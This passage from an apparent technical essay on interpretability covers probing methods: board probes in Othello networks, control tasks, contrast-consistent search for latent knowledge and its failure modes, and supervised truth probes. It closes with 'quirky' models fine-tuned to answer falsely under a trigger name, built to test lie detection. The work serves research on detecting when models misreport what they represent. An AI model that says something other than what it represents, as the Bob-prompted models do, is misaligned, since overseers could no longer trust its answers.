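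*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks the same thing by measuring how accurately the board can be predicted without working out any captures, as if every disc kept its original colour. This is the baseline for the probe, and the gap between it and perfect accuracy is the most that tracking captures can add. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached an accuracy of 0.99, closing 92 per cent of that gap. A non-linear probe did no better, so the result is unlikely to depend on computation inside the probe.

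A control task tests for a related problem, memorisation, by retraining the probe on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the language model ELMo to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe has to memorise such labels word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

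| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task but was much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units removed much of that ability with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

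*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. It extracted parts of speech by prompting the language model, and this method also got 74 per cent of the random labels right. Judged by selectivity, it looked like the worst probe of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect what the language model contributes, because the random labels are assigned by word and the model represents each word's identity.

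Control tasks are still in use, adapted to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising positions. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. The original probes' AUROC was higher by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another, so they must have used information besides position.

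A control task would probably not have detected that the Othello probes were converting ownership to colour. The conversion takes two hidden units per square, so a probe too small to memorise much could still do it.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues edited the activations to test whether the network uses the board, which a probe can't show. They chose a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe classified it as the opposite colour, then repeated this in each later layer, because information from the unedited board kept coming back. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the network's top $N$ predictions, counting the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

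Across 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors against the new board after editing, compared with 2.68 without editing. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, so it could not have appeared in the training data. The predictions for these boards averaged 0.06 errors after editing, compared with 2.59 without it.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. Shifting the representation of a square towards "mine" or "theirs" left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Shifting it towards "empty", as if nobody had played there, left 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had captured. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions depend on this information too.

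The simplest explanation is that the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) calls this the usual account and notes that linear boards appear even in models with one layer and one attention head. But Nanda and colleagues found that this explanation doesn't cover the whole game. From about move 30, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probes could read the full board correctly, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits still worked at this stage, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network seems to use the board together with some other method, so a test that assumed a single method could easily miss one of them.

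Separate linear probes treat "mine on D4" and "mine on E5" as unrelated, while *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts that combine to represent the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) sets up a family of games with different starting boards, rules for legal moves and rules for updating the board. The same list of moves can lead to different boards in different games, so a researcher has to specify which game's board to probe for.

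### Mappings that fit any network

An edit that changes behaviour as predicted may be much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends on how the researcher finds the edit. The paper studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, then checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

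One example is the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the first or second of the two names. Replacing its value with the value from a prompt with the other pattern changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". The network passes if a corresponding swap in its activations changes its answer too.

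To carry out the swap, the researcher needs an alignment map, $\phi$, which rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a new set of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for the algorithm's variable. The researcher replaces them with the ones from the other sentence, applies the inverse map and lets the network continue:

$$h \;\to\; \phi(h) \;\to\; \text{swap} \;\to\; \phi^{-1} \;\to\; \text{new } h.$$

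Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. If $\phi$ is linear, each variable must occupy a flat subspace of the activations, much like a direction, but if $\phi$ is a flexible neural network, a variable can be encoded in almost any form.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on $\phi$, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if five conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some setting that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order, and it must solve the task. Roughly, a map with all the information about the input can compute the answer the algorithm would give and produce activations that make the network output that answer.

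The team's experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Their language models had 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. Flexible maps still matched the algorithm perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, the match was over 80 per cent before any training.

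However, the match broke down when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, so these maps had learned something narrower than the algorithm. Linear maps tracked the largest model's progress on the task more closely, approaching a perfect match only once it was fully trained, though they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count the closer tracking in favour of linear representations but say they can't justify that formally. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

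The Othello edits hold up fairly well against this argument, even Li's non-linear ones. Sutter's maps were trained directly on the outputs they were supposed to produce, whereas the Othello probes were trained only to classify squares. Nothing in that training ensured that an edit would lead to the right moves, and the edits also worked on boards that no game could reach. But the probes needed the true board as a label. If researchers had only human opinions about the board to use as labels, a successful edit would show that the network uses whatever those opinions describe.

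### Chess concepts without human labels

People may have no labels for some of what a network represents because they don't have the concept. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that might be new to people.

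They used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of labels. In a given position, the search chooses one line of play and rejects others, and the researchers assumed that some concept, present more in one line than the other, explains the choice. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. They looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

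$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t.$$

When the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions in a single position, so the team narrowed them down by adding more rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

They first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors ranked unseen positions correctly 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Adding a strategic vector to the activations helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, and more accurate vectors helped more.

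The search for new concepts started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions exemplifying it. That version trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept a concept's vector only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

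Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

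In total, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a more aggressive square, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A later queen sacrifice, which would otherwise lose, works once the pawn has advanced. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

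The numbers are small, and the puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines, so the improvement could also come from getting used to its general style. A test on the earlier version of AlphaZero was better controlled, and it found that training on a concept's own positions helped more than training on random ones.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because the vectors come without definitions. Schut and colleagues related the bishop example to known concepts such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but two people could study the same puzzles and form different ideas that both fit. Matching AlphaZero's move doesn't show that a player has the concept behind it. In a puzzle about another concept, giving up material for space, one grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed part of the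 plan behind it. In a puzzle after the lesson, the same grandmaster chose a different move from AlphaZero's.

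## Finding truth without labels: contrast-consistent search

Schut and colleagues didn't need human labels because AlphaZero's search had already ranked some lines of play above others. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used logic instead. A clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe for truth should give them opposite answers. The team searched a language model's activations for directions that behave this way, assuming that few properties other than truth would. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). Because it never uses people's answers as training labels, they hoped it would avoid learning people's mistakes.

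### From questions to a loss

Here are four questions. Are cats mammals? Does 22 + 59 equal 237? Can people see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? Is Canberra the capital of Australia? The correct answers are yes, no, no and yes. Let's suppose most people get the last two wrong, because they have heard that the wall is visible from the Moon and think the capital is Sydney.

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair: the question followed by "Yes", and the same question followed by "No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the end of each. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true, since only one answer is correct. To remove the effect of the last word, the researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from the activations of each one, then does the same for the "No" texts.

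Suppose one activation rises by 10 when a text ends in "Yes", rises by 2 when the text is true, and falls by 2 when it is false.

| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes", normalised | "No", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 12 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Wall | 8 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Canberra | 12 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The averages are 10 and 0, and after normalisation only the effect of truth is left. This works because half of the correct answers are yes. If all of them were yes, every "Yes" text would have the value 12, and normalisation would remove the effect of truth along with that of the wording. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer, which required knowing the correct answers.

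The probe computes $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h + b)$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalised activations and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let $p_i^+$ be its output for the "Yes" text of question $i$, and $p_i^-$ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

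The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when at least one output is 0. The loss needs both terms because a probe that always outputs 0.5 makes the first term zero, and one that always outputs 0 makes the second term zero. Here is the loss for a probe partway through training.

| Question | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
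|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Wall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The average loss is about 0.21. To answer a question, the researcher averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. The four averages are 0.9, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6, so the probe's answers are yes, no, undecided and yes. A probe on the activation in the first table could do much better. With $\theta = 2$ and $b = 0$, it outputs 0.98 for every true text and 0.02 for every false one, so its loss is about 0.0003.

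With $\theta = -2$ the loss would be the same, but every answer would be reversed. Minimizing the loss sorts texts into two groups but doesn't show which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, which again uses the correct answers. They also described a way to avoid using them. If two statements are in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a falsehood. The group that the combined statement falls into is therefore the false one.

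### How well the probes answered

The team tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, classifying news articles and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with each model's zero-shot answers, which are the answers it gave the highest probability without seeing solved examples. They adjusted the cut-off between the two possible answers so that the model chose each one half the time. They also trained a supervised probe on correct labels to estimate the highest accuracy CCS could be expected to reach.

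| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The average leaves out T0 because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. The average gain of 4 percentage points depends heavily on T5, without which it would be just under 2 points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers.

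Other tests suggest that CCS does more than repeat a model's output. In one, the team put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of a prompt about an Amazon review, which made the model's output at the end of the prompt of little use. CCS still classified 93.7 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6 per cent for a method based on the outputs. Probes trained on one task also tended to work on others, so they were probably not just learning which label was common in a particular dataset.

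The test closest to the team's goal used misleading prompts. Each prompt began with absurd answers to unrelated questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. The team expected a model to imitate these and give false answers to whatever came next. Most of the models weren't much affected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. On the same model, CCS accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent in the encoder, the part that reads the text, but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent in the decoder, which produces the answer.

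Burns and colleagues found that correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect on UnifiedQA as absurd ones. The model may simply have struggled with an unusual input, so the results do not establish that it represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Burns and colleagues also did not test models that were trying to deceive anyone.

They also tried a much simpler method, which subtracts the normalised activations of each "No" text from those of its "Yes" text and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. Splitting the questions by their position along this direction gave an average accuracy of 70.1 per cent, only about a point below CCS. The simpler method doesn't require the two probabilities to add up to 1, so the consistency condition may have contributed little to CCS's results.

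### Any pattern of answers can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't favour truth at all. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question $q$, and define a probe by

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's answer is then yes exactly when $h(q) = 1$, whatever $h$ is.

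Each cell in the table gives the outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The last column is for a probe that responds to a random word at the end of the prompt, which is "banana" for the first two questions and "shed" for the others.

| Question | Truth | Common belief | "Banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Sum | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Wall | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Canberra | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

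All three probes have a loss of zero, as would a probe that gave any of the other 13 possible patterns of four answers. The probe for common belief gives the same answers as a human simulator, the reporter in the vault example that answers as a person would.

A second theorem shows that an imperfect probe can be turned into a probe for any other pattern without changing the loss. The conversion replaces each output $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the desired pattern differs from the probe's answer. For the sum, this changes the outputs from 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3. The consistency loss remains 0.01. The original confidence loss would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, but only because its formula rewards outputs near 0 and not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues fix this by taking the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which keeps the confidence loss at 0.04.

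The theorems show that these probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. With four questions and thousands of activations, linearity hardly restricts the probe. A linear probe can normally produce every pattern of answers except four yeses or four noes, which normalisation rules out by making the scores of the "Yes" texts average zero. Linearity is more restrictive on a larger dataset. Which of the remaining patterns the probe learns depends on the model, the prompts and the training algorithm, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason to expect that pattern to be truth.

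### Random words and Alice's opinions

To see what probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They used three models, the largest being Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In each experiment they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. They also used principal component analysis and a standard clustering algorithm, neither of which uses consistency.

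In the first experiment, the prompts asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended in "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, none of the unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment better than chance. Principal components and clustering predicted the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100 per cent accuracy. In a task about the topics of texts, however, principal components and clustering still found the right answers, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word.

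Real prompts are unlikely to end with "Banana", so the next experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The unsupervised methods mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Mentioning her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, but a model further trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions before the effect was as clear.

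Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the last word of the text matched the word that the prompt attributed to Alice. The result therefore doesn't prove that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes.

They also tried a version in which the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion about the text. Instead, it gave examples in which she named the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer, as Alice would. The same probes were accurate on other topics, so they had not failed in general. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic, even for texts about companies.

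Supervised probes worked well in all these experiments. The activations therefore contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods often picked out something else.

### Why prominent features win

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that CCS can learn the random word because a network may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "banana". A direction for "banana" alone would give both texts in a pair the same score, not opposite ones, because both end in the same word.

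Suppose some activation is 3 for the "positive" text and −3 for the "negative" one when both end in "banana", and 1 and −1 when both end in "shed". Normalisation subtracts the average of 2 from the "positive" texts and the average of −2 from the "negative" ones, which leaves 1 and −1 for "banana", and −1 and 1 for "shed". The two texts in each pair still have opposite values, but which text has the value above zero now depends only on the random word. A CCS probe can use this activation to predict the word, just as it could use the activation in the first table to predict truth.

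When several features satisfy the loss, the confidence term favours those with the largest effect on the activations. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with both terms of the loss and with each term alone. On film reviews, accuracy was 87 per cent with both terms, 81 with only the confidence term and 60 with only the consistency term. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99, 98 and 70 per cent, respectively. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence term to stop the probe from always outputting 0.5, but Schouten and Bloem found that preventing this in other ways didn't make up for leaving the term out.

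Their explanation is that consistency alone is too easy to achieve along directions where activations barely vary. If a pair's scores are 0.02 and 0.01, they sum to nearly zero but don't distinguish the two texts. Scores of 3 and −2.7 have a larger sum but distinguish the texts far better. The confidence term pulls the probe towards large scores, and so towards directions with high variance, whether or not these represent truth.

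Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to the size of the scores. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be tables with one row of normalised activations for each "Yes" and "No" text, and let $X$ contain the rows of both. A good direction $\theta$ makes

$$\frac{\lVert (X^+ + X^-)\,\theta \rVert}{\lVert X\theta \rVert}$$

small. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. It is about as accurate as CCS. The method assumes that the texts in each pair differ in only one relevant property. Where CCS gave unreliable results, Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets had failed to isolate a single property. The work that labels used to do has passed to whoever writes the pairs, who has to know which differences between the texts might matter.

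### Could more logic single out truth?

CCS uses only one rule of logic, so a natural response is to add more. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this kind of method is unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. In a later version, published in a philosophy journal, they reject recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and treat the question as an empirical one.

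In experiments on LLaMA 30b, they found that both CCS and a supervised probe failed to generalise "in very basic ways". In some cases CCS learned a feature that had no correlation with truth. Their conceptual objection to CCS is that although truth has to be consistent, consistency can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

The four questions are unrelated, so all 16 patterns of answers are logically possible. Each pattern also settles every statement that combines the four basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". Extra rules that check these combinations would therefore rule out none of the 16 patterns, even though 15 contain a mistake.

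The extra rules would still rule out some false candidates. For example, if every text, including the combined ones, ended in its own random word, the word after "cats are mammals and Canberra is the capital" would not follow from the words after its two parts. But the opinions of a person who reasons consistently would satisfy all the rules, even if that person was wrong about Canberra. Using "and" to identify the false group would then identify what the person disbelieves. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have this problem too, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe.

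Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

If the list were short, a few labels might be enough to choose from it. Looking up the capital of Australia would rule out the common belief in the example. It would be much harder to separate what the model knows from what the best-informed experts believe, because nobody could reliably label the questions on which the two differ.

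Researchers still use CCS despite this. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of how robust the recovered knowledge is, and interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. A low loss can't justify that interpretation, because a probe for a common mistake could have the same loss.

### Normalising within clusters

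Laurito and colleagues developed a fix for distractions like the random word. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, group pairs with similar averages into clusters, and normalise each cluster separately. In the example, all the "banana" pairs would form one cluster. Subtracting that cluster's averages, 3 and −3, leaves zero for both texts. The same happens with "shed", so the probe can no longer use the word.

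Truth should survive this because it has opposite effects on the two texts in a pair. In the first table, it adds 2 to one and subtracts 2 from the other. These effects cancel in the average, so the clusters should contain a mix of questions with yes answers and questions with no answers.

The team tested this on several models, mainly Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracy at judging film reviews when the prompts contained a distraction.

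| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Within clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The distractions were weaker than in the original experiments. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes in Mistral-7B, even though most of the probes classified sentiment no better than chance. They could not replicate the experiment about companies on any of the three models they tried.

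This method relies on two assumptions instead of labels. The first is that the average of a pair contains no information about whether the answer is yes. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need further study. The second is that, after clustering, truth is the most prominent difference left between the two texts.

Common belief could easily break the second assumption. Many people believe "People can see the wall from the Moon" and disbelieve its negation. If the model represents this common belief, the effect cancels in the pair's average just as truth does, so clustering can't detect it and normalisation won't remove it. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. Their method also barely changed how much the results depended on the prompt. On a dataset that included common misconceptions, CCS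 was right 66 per cent of the time with a plain prompt and 76 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 65 and 76 per cent.

### Changing the instructions instead of the answer

A contrast pair changes which answer the model reads. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) instead keeps the text fixed and changes the instructions. For example, a model might be given a question and a proposed answer, then asked either whether the answer is correct or whether it is incorrect. Its judgement of the answer should be the same in both cases, even though the two instructions require different responses.

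They first fitted an ordinary difference-of-means direction to correct labels using the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" The direction's average AUROC was 0.815 on that question but only 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect.

For example, suppose one activation is 1 when the model classifies an answer as correct and −1 when it classifies it as incorrect, and a second is 1 when the model is about to output "yes" and −1 when it is about to output "no". With the ordinary question, correct answers produce (1, 1) and incorrect ones (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). With the negated question, correct answers produce (1, −1) and incorrect ones (−1, 1). Both have a dot product of zero with (2, 2), so that direction no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

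For each text, the change in the question alters only the second activation. Jang and colleagues look for directions like this, along which the activations for the same text differ most between instructions. If the columns of $E$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and $w$ is the original direction, the corrected one is

$$w' = (I - EE^{\top})\,w,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example this turns (2, 2) into (2, 0), which works for both versions of the question. In the experiments, $E$ typically had about eight columns. The team didn't use the negated question about correctness to find them, yet AUROC on that question rose from 0.650 to 0.802. A direction fitted directly to correct labels for the negated question reached 0.805. For judgements about whether a response was safe, the method raised AUROC on the negated question from 0.480 to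 0.891.

The "label-free" in the title refers only to finding $E$. The original direction $w$ still came from ground-truth labels, so it would carry over any systematic errors in them. The method also assumes that changing the instructions doesn't change the model's judgement. To check this, the team estimated $E$ using only cases where the model expressed the same judgement under both instructions, and the results were similar.

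Jang and colleagues also replaced the correct labels with the model's own answers to the ordinary question. The corrected direction predicted those answers from activations on the negated question with a median AUROC of 0.924. Where the model's two answers contradicted each other, the direction still predicted the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.953. This could help when the wording of a question leads a model to answer wrongly, but only if the model's ordinary answers are right. If its ordinary answer is that people can see the Great Wall from the Moon, the method would recover that false answer under other instructions.

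## Truth probes trained on honest answers and tested on lies

Probes trained on correct labels still found the right answers in the same activations where unsupervised probes had learned to predict "banana" or someone's opinion. People can supply correct labels for many statements, such as which country a city is in. But a truth probe would be most useful on questions where a model may answer falsely and nobody can check. A supervised probe helps there only if the direction it finds on easy, honest cases still tracks truth when the model's answer is false.

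### Directions for simple facts

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used uncontroversial statements. Some named the country a city is in, others gave the English meaning of a Spanish word, and others compared two numbers. Other sets contained these statements negated or joined with "and" or "or".

To find where a model might represent truth, Marks and Tegmark's "The Geometry of Truth" gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether the statement was true. The experiment then replaced the activations, one position at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing them at the city's name changed the model's answer, as expected. Replacing them at the end of the statement also changed it, and by that position the model could already have combined the city with the country. The probes were trained on activations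 from the end of the statement.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements within a set separated along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Probes trained on one set often worked on others. Difference-of-means directions transferred about as well as those from other probes and had more influence on the output. Shifting the activations along these directions led the models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

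Negation was an exception. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements like "Paris is in France" was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the statement contains "is" or "is not", so close association tends to indicate that a plain statement is true but that a negated one is false. A probe trained only on plain statements can use either truth or association, but one trained on both kinds of statement has to rely on truth. Reliance on association may explain some of the failures on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann reported.

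Negated statements also help rule out that a probe only measures how likely a text is. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for the statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations, so a probe that works on both sets can't be measuring likelihood alone.

It could still be detecting common belief. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, so $C$ and $J$ agree on all of them.

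### More datasets and more context

A probe can do well on one dataset and barely beat guessing on others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring truthfulness. The probe classified 82 per cent of new answers from the same dataset correctly, but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. Asking the model whether the answers were correct worked better, at 63 per cent.

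The team then trained probes on more than 40 datasets and tested them on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, and about ten examples from each were enough for good results. This fits the account of negation, since a feature that happens to correlate with truth in one dataset is unlikely to do so in 40. However, the probes could still learn a bias shared by all the datasets. Most of the wrong answers were randomly chosen options or falsehoods written by another model, so the experiment didn't test whether a probe could detect when a model gives an answer that it represents as wrong.

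A probe's output for a statement also depends on the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on statements such as "The children are wet" placed after premises such as "Four children are playing in some water". The probes' outputs generally changed in response to relevant premises, as they should, but they often also changed in response to irrelevant ones, including strings of random characters.

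When the earlier text contains a false premise, a model could evaluate the next statement by assuming the premise is true or by using its own assessment of it, and the results can differ. Suppose a report on the vault begins with the false claim that nobody has touched the camera. A probe that tracks what follows from the text so far might then give "The diamond is safe" a high score, even if the model represents the tampering.

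### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

To test probes on false answers, researchers need a model that represents the truth but says something else, and they need to know the truth themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob".

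Bob's errors are systematic. When checking addition, for example, he accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. Alice accepts 22 + 59 = 81 and rejects 22 + 59 = 91, while Bob does the reverse. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

The team trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered, as in weak-to-strong generalisation, but used AUROC instead of accuracy. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor, which replaces the weak supervisor's score, is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. Both use the last layer. In a harder version of the test, the team trained the probe only on the easiest quarter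 of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a developer who can check only easy answers.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
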